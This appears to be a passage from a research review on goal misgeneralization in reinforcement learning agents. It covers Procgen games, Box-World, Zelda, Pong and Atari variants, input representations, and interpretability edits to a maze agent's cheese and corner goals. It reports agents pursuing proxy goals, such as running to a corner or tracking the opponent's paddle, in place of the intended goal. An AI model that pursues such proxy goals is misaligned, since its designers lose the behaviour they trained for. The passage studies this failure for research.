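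Heist scores are hard to interpret without a random-play baseline. The game pays 10 points for a completed level and nothing otherwise, so average scores can be converted to completion rates. The trained agents completed about 29% of new levels, and random play completed about 32%. Agents that trained for 25 million steps scored 6.94 on their training levels but only 3.00 on new ones. In those runs, the drop from training to new levels was 1.06 points larger for the IMPALA encoder than for the feature pyramid, a highly significant difference. But neither network scored clearly above random play on new levels, so the difference is weak evidence about which one had learned something general.

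Keshari's agents mostly had less training than is standard, and he did not test Impoola or Maze. He also examined the published code of 12 Procgen projects. All 11 that tested agents on new levels sampled actions from PPO and similar agents, nine of them without an explicit setting where the code runs the test. Impoola's code sampled actions for PPO and selected them greedily for DQN, with both encoders.

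Trumpp and colleagues describe zero on the rescaled scores as the score of a random agent, but according to Keshari, the benchmark's designers obtained it from a policy trained without access to the screen. In the easy version of CoinRun, this policy scored 5 out of 10, so it reached the coin in about half the levels. Random play scores −0.34 on this scale. A score just above zero therefore shows that seeing the screen helped a little, perhaps only in avoiding obstacles.

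The same problem could affect tests with a moved coin or cheese. An agent that samples its actions wanders more, so it may reach the moved object by accident more often. A greedy agent may get stuck on the way to either target. A comparison between networks should therefore use the same rule for choosing actions in both and report how often each agent gets stuck.

### Earlier comparisons of networks

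Pooling has not always helped. In *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018) built a game in which a rectangle moves right and has to jump over an obstacle. The jump succeeded only from one exact distance. An agent could learn this distance, which was the same in every layout, or memorize where to jump in each layout it trained on. The researchers trained agents on six combinations of obstacle position and floor height and tested them on the other 1,265. Their standard network solved all six training layouts but only 36 of the others. Replacing its fully connected layers with max pooling did not help. Showing the game at random places within a larger screen during training raised the number to 1,263.

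The network's strides may explain why pooling failed here. Its three convolutional layers had strides of 4, 2 and 1, so its features kept their values only when the scene shifted by a multiple of 8 pixels. At the moment of the jump, the agent and obstacle can line up with the resulting grid of 8-by-8-pixel cells in 64 ways, and six training layouts cover at most six of them. The researchers did not test this explanation.

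Depth can matter even when the number of parameters hardly changes. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) compared three networks: an older one with three convolutional layers and about 600,000 parameters, the IMPALA encoder with 622,000, and a deeper version of IMPALA with 823,000. The deeper networks generalized better in CoinRun. The ranking was the same in artificial tasks where half of each image showed the state in a consistent form and the other half showed it in a form that changed between levels.

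The researchers then showed the networks only the half that changed, so they could succeed only by memorizing each level. In a simple control task, the older network could memorize 30 levels but not 50, and the IMPALA encoder could memorize two but not five. The deepest network had the most parameters but could not memorize even two. Architecture therefore affected which cues a network could easily use.

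Song and colleagues also trained 16 larger networks on 100 levels of CoinRun. All scored 9 or 10 on those levels, but between 2.5 and 6.5 on new ones. An attention network that received raw pixels from a reduced image scored lowest on the new levels. Several convolutional networks scored only 3.0 there, close to Keshari's figure for random play in a later version of the game. They had apparently learned almost nothing that carried over from the training levels.

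Agents with a better encoder still used a misleading cue. In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where agents earned reward for moving right, they relied on the score and timer at the top of the screen because these changed as the level progressed. Blacking out that part of the image raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for the older network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the IMPALA encoder.

Whether a change of architecture helps can also depend on the training algorithm. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) gave the network several recent frames instead of one and used 3D convolutions, whose filters cover time as well as space. With VSOP, an algorithm designed to explore more effectively than PPO, these changes and a larger network reduced the average gap to optimal play on new levels from 0.58 to 0.36.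 With PPO, the extra frames and 3D convolutions did not help overall and worsened performance on some games. They suspect that PPO does not collect enough informative experience to benefit from the changes.

Giving a policy several frames also changes which rules it can express. A policy that sees the last eight frames can tell which way the agent has been moving. It could therefore learn "keep going the same way" without relying on a visible wall or a character that faces forwards. The researchers measured only scores, so they could not tell whether agents learned such rules.

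### Attention in Box-World

The clearest advantage for attention comes from Box-World, a game that *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) introduced to test reasoning about relations. An agent moves around a 12-by-12-pixel room containing coloured keys and locked boxes at random positions. Each key opens a lock of the same colour, and most boxes contain another key. The agent has to open the right sequence of boxes to reach a white gem. Opening a wrong box uses up a key and makes the level unsolvable.

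Two small convolutional layers processed the image, and the network then added two channels containing each cell's coordinates. Attention blocks compared every cell with every other, and the network max-pooled their output over the whole room before passing it to the final layers. The comparison network used more convolutional layers in place of the attention blocks.

| Test | With attention | With convolution |
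|---|---|---|
| Levels like those in training | over 98% | under 75% |
| 6 boxes in sequence (at most 4 in training) | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes in sequence | over 88% | 0% |
| Key and lock combinations never needed in training | 97% | 13% |

The difference may arise partly because attention can compare a key and its lock in one step even when they are at opposite ends of the room, while a convolutional network needs many layers to bring their features together. The same change made much less difference in seven small tasks from the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The attention network had the higher average score in five, tied in one and scored lower in one.

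The test with new key and lock combinations comes close to measuring which rule an agent learned. During training, these combinations appeared only on paths that led to a dead end, so "open the lock that matches the key, if it leads to the gem" and "never use this key on this lock" earned the same reward. The attention agent followed the general rule in nearly all the test levels. When the convolutional agent failed, it may have learned to avoid these combinations or simply not found the right sequence, as often happened in familiar levels too. Zambaldi and colleagues reported how many levels each agent solved but not which boxes the unsuccessful agents opened. Both rules also concern how to reach the gem, so the test does not show whether attention changes an agent's final goal.

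### Moved goals with different networks

No published study appears to repeat the moved-coin or moved-cheese test with several types of network while keeping the levels and training method fixed. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) compares attention policies in Maze, using the same PPO settings, the same convolutional encoder and ten seeds for each policy, but it measures their reward on unseen levels of the usual kind.

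High scores on such levels do not show what an agent would learn from ambiguous training. Standard Maze places the cheese at random in both training and testing, so an agent that always goes to one corner loses reward during training. A pooled network that does well there has learned to find cheese, but going to the corner was never an equally rewarding alternative. In standard CoinRun, by contrast, running right can earn as much as seeking the coin, so a high score does not show which of the two the agent learned.

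The theory predicts different results in the two games. When the cheese in Maze is always in the corner, a pooled network that learns to respond to cheese should respond to it elsewhere too. But it could also learn to recognise the corner from its walls, so pooling might weaken the goal of reaching the corner without removing it. In CoinRun, pooling should do little to stop an agent learning to run past the coin, because a constant preference for moving right does not depend on the feature maps.

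Existing methods can test both predictions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their trained policies on both the proxy goal and the intended goal, over 256 levels where the two differed, and did not use the proxy score in training. Scoring policies with flattening and pooled encoders in the same way, after training them with the coin or cheese in its usual place, would show whether changing the architecture also changes the goal.

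## Controlled comparisons: agent-centred views, shifted images and object lists

Researchers can also change the network's input instead of its architecture. Centring the picture on the agent, training on shifted copies of the picture, or replacing the picture with a list of objects can each supply an invariance that the network's layers lack. Most comparisons of inputs measure only scores, but in a simplified version of *Zelda* and in *Pong*, researchers also worked out which rule the agents were following.

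### Centring and turning the view

In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) trained the same small convolutional network on several views of the same grid games. Centring moves the picture so the player's character is always in the middle. Turning rotates the picture so the character always faces up, and rotates the chosen action back before the game carries it out. Cropping shows only the character's surroundings, so a cropped view is always centred too.

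The game Simple Zelda comes close to testing for a direction goal. The character starts in the middle of a room without inner walls and has to fetch a key and reach a door. The key and door are always to the left of the start in training and to the right in the test. The table shows the percentage of test levels won in three games, averaged over three networks per view.

| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Solarfox |
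|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.4 | 49.0 |
| Turned | 70.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 86.1 |
| Centred and turned | 49.0 | 0.9 | 55.1 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 90.7 |
| Centred, cropped and turned | 62.9 | 22.0 | 86.4 |

In Simple Zelda, every version won nearly all its training levels. Ye and colleagues looked at the paths of agents that failed the test and found that these agents had simply learned to go left. The scores fit the theory of symmetries. Centring the view removes absolute position but still lets an agent learn "always go left", and it barely improved the scores. Turning the view makes "left" depend on which way the character faces, so an agent that cannot tell the compass direction cannot prefer the left side of the room.

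At first, agents kept going left even in a centred, cropped and turned view, because the character's own pixels turned with the picture and revealed its orientation. Ye and colleagues therefore replaced the character with a plain square. They also made it start in a random direction, so that a memorized opening sequence would not work.

The agents with a turned view should arguably have done better. The training and test sets each contain 1,190 levels, described as every possible arrangement on one side of the room, which matches the number of ways to place a key and a door on 35 cells (35 × 34). Rotating a training level by half a turn produces a test level, so an agent with a perfectly turned view has already seen every test scene while facing the other way. Either something still revealed the compass direction or the match was not exact. The key and door turn with the picture, which could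 have revealed the direction, but replacing every object with a square did not improve the results.

The best view depended on the game. In Solarfox, where a spaceship collects diamonds while avoiding bullets and the edges of the map, turning the view without centring it lowered the win rate even on training levels, from 87.7% to 29.5%. In the full Zelda game, which has walls, enemies and only five training levels, the agent needed all three changes to win more than about 5% of new levels. In a fourth game, Boulder Dash, no view raised the win rate on new levels above 1%, and the agents also did poorly on the training levels.

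### Goals that remain possible in a centred view

The mouse's four rules show what each view excludes. The table is for a mouse with no memory on a square board with visible walls, where nothing in the turned view reveals the compass direction.

| Rule | Centred | Centred and cropped | Centred and turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the top right cell | yes, measured from the walls | only when the corner is in view | no, because the four corners look alike |
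| Go up and right | yes | yes | no |
| Go just right of the bowl | yes | only when the bowl is in view | no, but "go next to the bowl" is possible |
| Go to the cheese | yes | only when the cheese is in view | yes |

A centred view therefore excludes fewer proxy goals than you might expect from its name. In CoinRun, agents still learned to run right even though the camera follows them. Memory can also make some of the excluded goals learnable again. An agent that always starts facing the same way can work out its compass direction by keeping track of its turns, which is another reason to randomize the start.

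Ye and colleagues point out that cropping also discards global information, so an agent might not notice a distant enemy that it should deal with before the enemy grows stronger.

### Carrying a skill over to new objects

A centred view can also help an agent apply a skill to new objects. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to follow written instructions in a room of 9 by 9 cells (*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*). The agent learned to fetch ten objects by name and to carry three of them to a bed. They then tested whether it could carry the other seven there. The network had convolutional layers, a flattening step and a memory, and each condition had five runs.

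| View | Correct in the test |
|---|---|
| Fixed, whole room visible | 40% |
| Centred on the agent, 5 by 5 cells visible | 60% |
| Centred on the agent, whole room visible | 64% |
| First-person view of a similar 3D room | 63% |

The agent did about as well with a centred view of the whole room as with a small window, so Hill and colleagues attribute the gain to the frame of reference. This control matters because a small window hides part of the room and forces the agent to remember it, which might itself have made its behaviour more robust. The agent always appears at the same place in a centred view, whereas in a fixed view an agent carrying a picture frame can appear in any of 81 cells. A network that flattens its feature maps has different weights for different parts of the room.

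The agents with a fixed view sometimes put the wrong object on the bed or ran out of time. Because the instruction always named the goal, the experiment shows how well an agent can apply a familiar goal to new objects, but not which goal it would infer from reward alone.

### Teaching an invariance with shifted images

Data augmentation trains a network on transformed copies of its input. A built-in invariance holds whatever the network's weights. Augmentation leaves the network free to respond differently to a scene $s$ and its shifted copy $T_v s$ but makes this costly in training. One way to do so is to add a penalty to the ordinary training loss $L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights:

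$$L(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s,v}\Big[D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid T_v s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ measures how much the two sets of action probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The simpler method omits the penalty and trains on the shifted pictures. Either way, the network learns the invariance only approximately, and only for the kinds and sizes of shift it was trained on.

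Random shifts can change the rule an agent learns, as in the jumping game of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, where shifting raised the number of new layouts solved from 36 to 1,263 out of 1,265. The researchers explain that an agent that knows the coordinates of everything can still succeed in two ways. It can compute its distance to the obstacle, or use the obstacle's position to recognize the layout and then jump at a memorized place. With six training layouts, the second method requires only six memorized places. The researchers showed the game at up to 441 positions on a larger screen, which raises that number to up to 2,646, while the relative rule still needs only one distance.

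The shifts may also have solved the problem that the network's strides caused, because shifts of up to 20 pixels in each direction cover all 64 ways the agent and obstacle can line up with the network's internal grid.

In another version, Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained the agent to remove information about which layout it was in from a hidden layer. The agent learned to do this and still solved the training layouts, but it did no better on new ones. Removing this information is therefore not enough to teach an agent the relation it needs.

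The main limitation for goals is that shifting the image moves everything in it together, so cheese in the corner of the maze stays in the corner. Augmentation can discourage the rule "go to this spot on the screen", but an agent that follows "go to the corner" or "go right" gets exactly as much reward as before.

Some transformations can impair learning. If a researcher mirrors the training images but not the actions, the mouse cannot learn to head for the cheese. Random colour changes make colour useless as a cue, which could steer an agent towards recognizing the cheese by shape. In Heist, however, keys open locks of the same colour, so these changes could hide information the agent needs.

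### Image augmentation in Procgen

RAD (2020), the standard augmentation method, applies simple transformations to the agent's images during training. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) compared RAD with their own method on five Procgen games. Their method leaves the images unchanged and adds noise to the encoder's output along the directions in which that output varied most during training. The comparison also included ordinary PPO and seven other methods.

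| Game | Agent's place on the screen | Result at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish | varies in both directions | noise in the encoder's output did best |
| Dodgeball | varies in both directions | noise in the encoder's output was slightly ahead |
| Heist | varies in both directions | CTRL, which adds a self-supervised training task, was clearly best |
| Jumper | constant | RAD reached high scores, and noise was competitive |
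| Plunder | varies horizontally | noise and another method, SGQN, were about equal in the lead |

The noise method outperformed RAD in four of the five games, and the exception was apparently Jumper. If RAD worked mainly by teaching shift invariance, it should have helped least in Jumper, where the camera already follows the agent. One game is too little evidence to reject that explanation, especially since the comparison does not separate shifts from other transformations. Zelezetsky and colleagues also chose the strength and timing of the noise separately for each game, which favours their method.

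They designed the method to cope with new backgrounds, lighting and textures, none of which change the intended goal. This is especially clear in their diagnostic game, which rewards only moving right. An agent could become much more robust to new textures and still follow a proxy.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

An object list replaces the picture with each object's type, coordinates and other properties. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that process such a list in steps a person can inspect. An extractor lists the objects, and fixed functions then compute values such as the horizontal distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions based on these values. The researchers then converted the network into a decision tree, a series of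 yes-or-no questions such as "is the flag more than 15 pixels away?"

On nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as convolutional agents or better. In Pong, however, the decision tree showed that the agent placed its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent follows the ball with a short delay, so its paddle and the ball are at almost the same height (correlation 0.996 over 100,000 frames of random play). Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle was also the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

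Let $y_{\text{own}}$, $y_{\text{ball}}$ and $y_{\text{opp}}$ be the heights of the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. The agent could try to reduce either of two differences:

$$y_{\text{ball}} - y_{\text{own}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad y_{\text{opp}} - y_{\text{own}}$$

The two rules use the same frame of reference and differ only in which object they follow. Both rely on relative positions, which do not change when the whole scene shifts, so neither an agent-centred view nor shifted training images would have prevented the error.

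The researchers then changed the game without retraining the agents. In one version the opponent was invisible but still played, and in another it stood still after returning the ball. With the invisible opponent, the scores of both the object-based and the convolutional agents fell to about the level of random play. Maps of the pixels that mattered most to the convolutional agents had not revealed this weakness, since they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

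Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the test. If the opponent is invisible, the agent has lost the input it relied on, so its failure could be just a loss of capability. An agent that skilfully lines up with a motionless opponent while the ball goes past is a better example of goal misgeneralization. Scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases. The decision tree provides the most direct evidence of the rule the agent follows.

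To correct the agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the object list and trained again. The new agent could play the original game. It could therefore also play the version with an invisible opponent, because hiding the opponent no longer changed its input. The correction still required a person to read the tree, recognize the shortcut and know that the agent could do without the opponent. Adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

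### Object masks

A mask keeps the image format but blanks out everything except the objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) compared several masks with ordinary pixels and with an object list. Scores in Pong range from −21 to 21.

| Input | Original game | Opponent stops moving | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-scale pixels | 21.00 | −4.38 | not reported |
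| Objects as they look, background removed | 21.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 21.00 | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| Boxes coloured by type of object | 21.00 | 8.25 | 21.00 |
| One image layer per type of object | 21.00 | 12.44 | 21.00 |
| Object list | 21.00 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

All six agents played the original game perfectly. The object list produced the worst results in the altered versions, although it contains the same objects as the masks. Blüml and colleagues attribute the difference to convolution, which favours relations between nearby objects. The agent's paddle touches the ball but never the opponent's paddle, whereas a list presents all coordinates in the same way.

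This explanation is incomplete, because the agent with ordinary pixels also used convolution and did badly when the opponent stopped. It differed from the most successful masked agent mainly in seeing the background, which is nearly plain in Pong. Some results also varied widely. With white boxes, for example, the interval around the score of 11.25 ran from −2 to 20.

Masks can also remove important information. In *River Raid*, the player flies a jet along a river, which the masks hide. In the original game, masked and pixel agents both scored roughly 8,000 points. In a version with a straight river, the pixel agent scored 6,689, while the masked agents all scored below 3,000. Perhaps the masked agents had used the positions of other objects to learn bank locations specific to the original game.

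### Altered Atari games

Pong is one of many games in which a small change exposes a shortcut. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on versions of Atari games that should be no harder than the originals. For example, in the modified *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars stand still. In the modified *Space Invaders*, the shields are shifted by 1 or 3 pixels.

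One study compared people and agents on 15 games, each with one change. People improved in 13 of them. The convolutional agents lost much of their score in most games, and even the best of them, IMPALA, lost more than half its score in 10. New colours hardly affected the object-based agents, as expected if their object lists contain no colour, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops. The decision-tree agents did best among the object-based agents, losing less than 30% of their score in nine games.

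IMPALA's average score on the altered games stayed above the human level. IMPALA used a larger network than the other pixel-based agents, but also a different training algorithm, so this comparison cannot show whether the larger network was the reason.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) makes more precise tests possible by rewriting more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can change their rules and layouts directly. In *Kangaroo*, for example, they can move the ladders, which was impossible with the earlier method of editing the original game's memory. PPO agents trained on the rewritten games generally did worse on altered versions and rarely did better. Training for 100 million steps on one graphics processor takes under an hour from pixels and under 17 minutes from object lists, so tests with many seeds are now practical. The main measure is still the change in score,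 and a researcher would have to record where the agents go to identify a proxy goal.

### Place goals in an object list

A list of coordinates does not force an agent to pursue objects. Suppose a single linear layer receives the columns of the cheese and the mouse, $c$ and $m$, and learns how many columns the mouse still has to go to the right:

$$\text{output} = \alpha c + \beta m + \gamma$$

In training, the cheese is always in the same column, $c_0$. The layer fits the data perfectly if $\beta = -1$ and $\alpha c_0 + \gamma = c_0$. Perfect fits include $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, which steers towards the cheese, $\alpha = 0$ and $\gamma = c_0$, which steers towards a fixed column, and many mixtures of the two.

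Which one the layer learns depends on how the list expresses position. Each training update changes $\alpha$ by $c_0$ times as much as it changes $\gamma$. If both start at zero, training ends with

$$\alpha = \frac{c_0^2}{c_0^2 + 1}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{c_0}{c_0^2 + 1}$$

On the five-column board, the cheese moves from column 5 to column 1 after training. The same layer, trained the same way, then steers towards three different places.

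| How the list gives the column | Value of $c_0$ | Value of $\alpha$ | Where the mouse heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column number | 5 | 0.96 | about column 1 |
| Fraction of the board's width | 1 | 0.5 | column 3 |
| Distance from column 5 | 0 | 0 | column 5 |

The mouse thus learns an object goal, a place goal or a compromise between the two, depending only on the scale and origin of the coordinates. Deeper networks with random starting weights will not follow the formula exactly, but the same ambiguity applies to them.

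Measuring every position from the agent removes this ambiguity. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) subtracted the position and velocity of a chosen object, the anchor, from those of all the others. In Atari games, the anchor is usually the player's character. They trained agents on 13 games with five seeds each, and scored them on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

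| Network | Absolute coordinates | Relative coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 1.10 |

A convolutional agent that had to find the objects itself from pixels scored 0.69, higher than both object-based agents with absolute coordinates. On altered versions of the games, the transformer lost 30% of its score with absolute coordinates and 4% with relative ones. This comparison is unusually well controlled because the two transformers differed only in how the input expressed position.

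Relative coordinates still permit place goals if the list includes something that never moves. Let $\ell$ be the position of a wall or another fixed object, $m$ the agent's position and $q$ an unmarked place. Then

$$q - m = (\ell - m) + (q - \ell)$$

The first term on the right is in the list, and the second is a constant the network can learn. Derstroff and colleagues mention such landmarks as an advantage, since some games require an agent to know where it is. Relative coordinates would not remove the Pong shortcut either. If positions are measured from the agent's own paddle, the list still contains the heights of both the ball and the opponent, so the agent can follow the opponent instead of the ball just as easily.

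### What the extractor and the relations decide

An object list leaves part of the problem to its designer, who must decide what to include. Most of the Atari experiments took their lists from the game's memory, which gives almost perfect positions. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse extractor by dropping 5% of detections and adding random position errors of about 3 pixels. Performance fell noticeably in only one of the nine games, Kangaroo. Imprecise positions therefore seem to be a smaller problem than choosing what to include.

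Which properties an object list should include depends on the game. Colour is irrelevant in *Pong*, but in *Ms. Pac-Man* it distinguishes dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones. Delfosse and colleagues selected the properties and relations for each game by hand, and they acknowledge that their lists do not describe the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man*. An agent that cannot see the walls can still learn which way to turn at each location, but what it has learned becomes wrong when the maze changes.

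Decision trees depend more on computed relations than neural networks do. When Delfosse and colleagues removed these relations and left only the coordinates, the networks did significantly worse in only one of the nine games, while the trees did worse in six. This is because a network can subtract one coordinate from another, whereas a tree that compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold has to approximate "the ball is above my paddle" in steps. In Pong the paddle is 16 pixels tall and can be at heights from 34 to 190, so covering the range to within one paddle length takes about ten steps.

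The extractor also determines what counts as the same object. If it labels both a yellow line and a yellow gem as "goal", the agent will treat them as the same, regardless of how its own network weighs colour and shape. An extractor that learned that label from yellow lines alone could make this mistake, and the ambiguity between colour and shape would then be in the extractor instead of the policy. But a researcher can test an extractor on labelled pictures of lines and gems in every colour, and correct it before training an agent.

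## Inspection of trained networks: where the goal is represented

A policy that receives only pixels has no readable list of objects, so researchers record its activations, the values its layers compute, and change some of them to see whether the agent goes somewhere else. These experiments show how a network stores a goal and which layers use it. Each study inspected only one or two types of network, so the evidence does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

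### Two goals in one maze network

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 Maze networks with different cheese regions, and Mini and colleagues mainly inspected the one whose region was 5 by 5 squares. This network goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. It is a wide version of the IMPALA encoder, with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters.

Mini and colleagues tested whether they could predict the mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner. Procgen mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads to any square. The decision square is where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. From 10,000 mazes, they kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. A logistic regression on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that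 it would.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without this distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top right corner, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The negative coefficients mean the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. An agent with a pure object goal would ignore that distance, and one with a pure place goal would reach the cheese only by accident.

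The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because walls make it irrelevant to how long the mouse takes to reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. Convolution could contribute to this, since nearby pixels usually influence a feature more than distant ones. But the two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. The researchers repeated the regression on each of the 13 networks trained with regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15. The coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square was zero or positive in four of them, while the other two coefficients were negative in all 13.

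### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the image has become 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 whose values tracked the cheese's position. To test whether the network used those 11, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze, repeating the test across 200 mazes. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

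A second test averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels changed the probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was in a random place. For 11 random channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. The selected channels therefore depend on the cheese's position, but they also carry other information that affects the policy. The researchers considered this result somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese.

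They then edited the map directly. Setting a single value in channel 55 to +5.5, out of 32,768 values at that stage, often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each target square:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

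In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this measure averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a smaller edit to all 11 channels. These numbers look high because the measure corrects for path length. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without deviating only 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695, 2.6% of the time. It could still arrive after a detour, but the measure does not count detours.

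Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Convolutional layers treat every cell alike apart from edge effects, so this difference could come from the separate weights after flattening or from competition with the corner goal.

These channels record the cheese's absolute position, yet they serve an object goal. Suppose a later layer sends the mouse to the cell $u$ where a map $h(u)$ is highest. With $c$ for the position of the cheese, the map could take either of two forms:

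$$h(u) = q(u - c) \qquad \text{or} \qquad h(u) = r(u)$$

In the first map, the peak moves with the cheese, which gives an object goal, while in the second it stays in a fixed cell, which gives a place goal. The later layer is the same in both. Editing channel 55 to put a peak at an unmarked square therefore gives the mouse a temporary place goal.

### Vectors for the cheese and the corner

Mini and colleagues also changed all 128 maps at once. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations:

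$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(\text{maze with cheese}) - A(\text{maze without cheese})$$

Subtracting this "cheese vector" at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. It often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more.

The vector from one maze also worked in others, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of where it was in the first maze, so the vector represents "cheese at this spot" rather than a general attraction to cheese. This is expected, because the difference is taken separately in each cell of the feature maps.

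To make a corner vector, the researchers edited a maze so that a path reached further into the top right, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. When the researchers added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both effects appeared, so the two goals seem to be at least partly separate in the network.

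The corner vector comes from two mazes that differed only in their walls. A path to the extreme top right strengthened the mouse's tendency to go there, so the network's corner goal depends partly on the visible layout and not just on a fixed location in the image.

### Channel 121

An informal student project traced the same network's corner goal to the last convolutional layer, just before flattening. The student compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so the path to the cheese started upward in one and rightward in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two mazes. Its values were high only around the mouse, and their sum was high when the path to the cheese led up.

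When the cheese was in the training region, a sum above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of the cases with a high sum, but this usually took it away from the cheese and towards the corner. The student did not control for the mouse's distance from the two targets, which may exaggerate the contrast.

To test the channel's influence, the student put the cheese in the bottom right corner of 1,000 smaller mazes. Intervening on the channel raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The sampling error is about 2 percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the mouse still failed in nearly half the mazes. Other channels play similar roles, and channel 73 appears to have the same role for "right" as channel 121 has for "up".

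By this layer, the network has turned locations on the map into a direction for the mouse. The signal does not need the flattening step, because the sum of a feature map is its mean multiplied by the number of cells, so global average pooling would change only its scale. A network with pooling could therefore represent a corner goal in this form if its convolutional layers can locate the corner, though training might not produce such a channel.

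The student guessed that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and later learned to seek cheese, without fully losing the first goal. Brown and Young found that early goals can persist this way, but in agents trained on separate tasks in sequence. Testing the guess would require saved copies of the maze network from different points in its training.

### Keys in Heist

A master's project from 2026 examined an agent with several targets, using a smaller network with five convolutional layers trained on Heist for about 800 million steps. A level can contain blue, green and red keys, which the agent must collect in that order to reach a gem. In a test maze with no locks and one object at a random place in each of four arms, the agent still took the blue key first about 93% of the time. Because the objects changed places, a goal of reaching a particular location could not explain this preference.

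Unlike the maze network, which had channels for the cheese, this network had no separate channels for the individual keys. The same channels responded to every object, at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every value in the last convolutional layer made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate after these changes, although very large changes made it more likely to collect nothing.

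The feature maps also marked the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit with strongly negative values, which rose towards zero around each object once the agent had collected it. Setting the values to zero in three of the four arms sent the agent into the remaining arm in every trial. After the objects were swapped between arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms. Changing 13 of the 32 channels was enough for this effect.

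The agent preferred a kind of object, but the researcher could redirect it by editing activations at particular places. Setting activations to zero gives better evidence about how the network normally operates than adding large constants does, because zero is within their usual range. Most of the results come from one saved version of one network.

### Objects in CoinRun

A network can detect an object without pursuing it. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues inspected a CoinRun network with five convolutional layers and no memory. They found features in its third layer that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies, then traced how these features affected the critic's estimate of success.

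To check that they had identified the features correctly, they removed some of them. If $v$ is the combination of channels that represents buzzsaws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes that combination from the activations, because $Pv = 0$, and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They built this step into the next layer's weights and tested each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels that each network failed because of a particular hazard.

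| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
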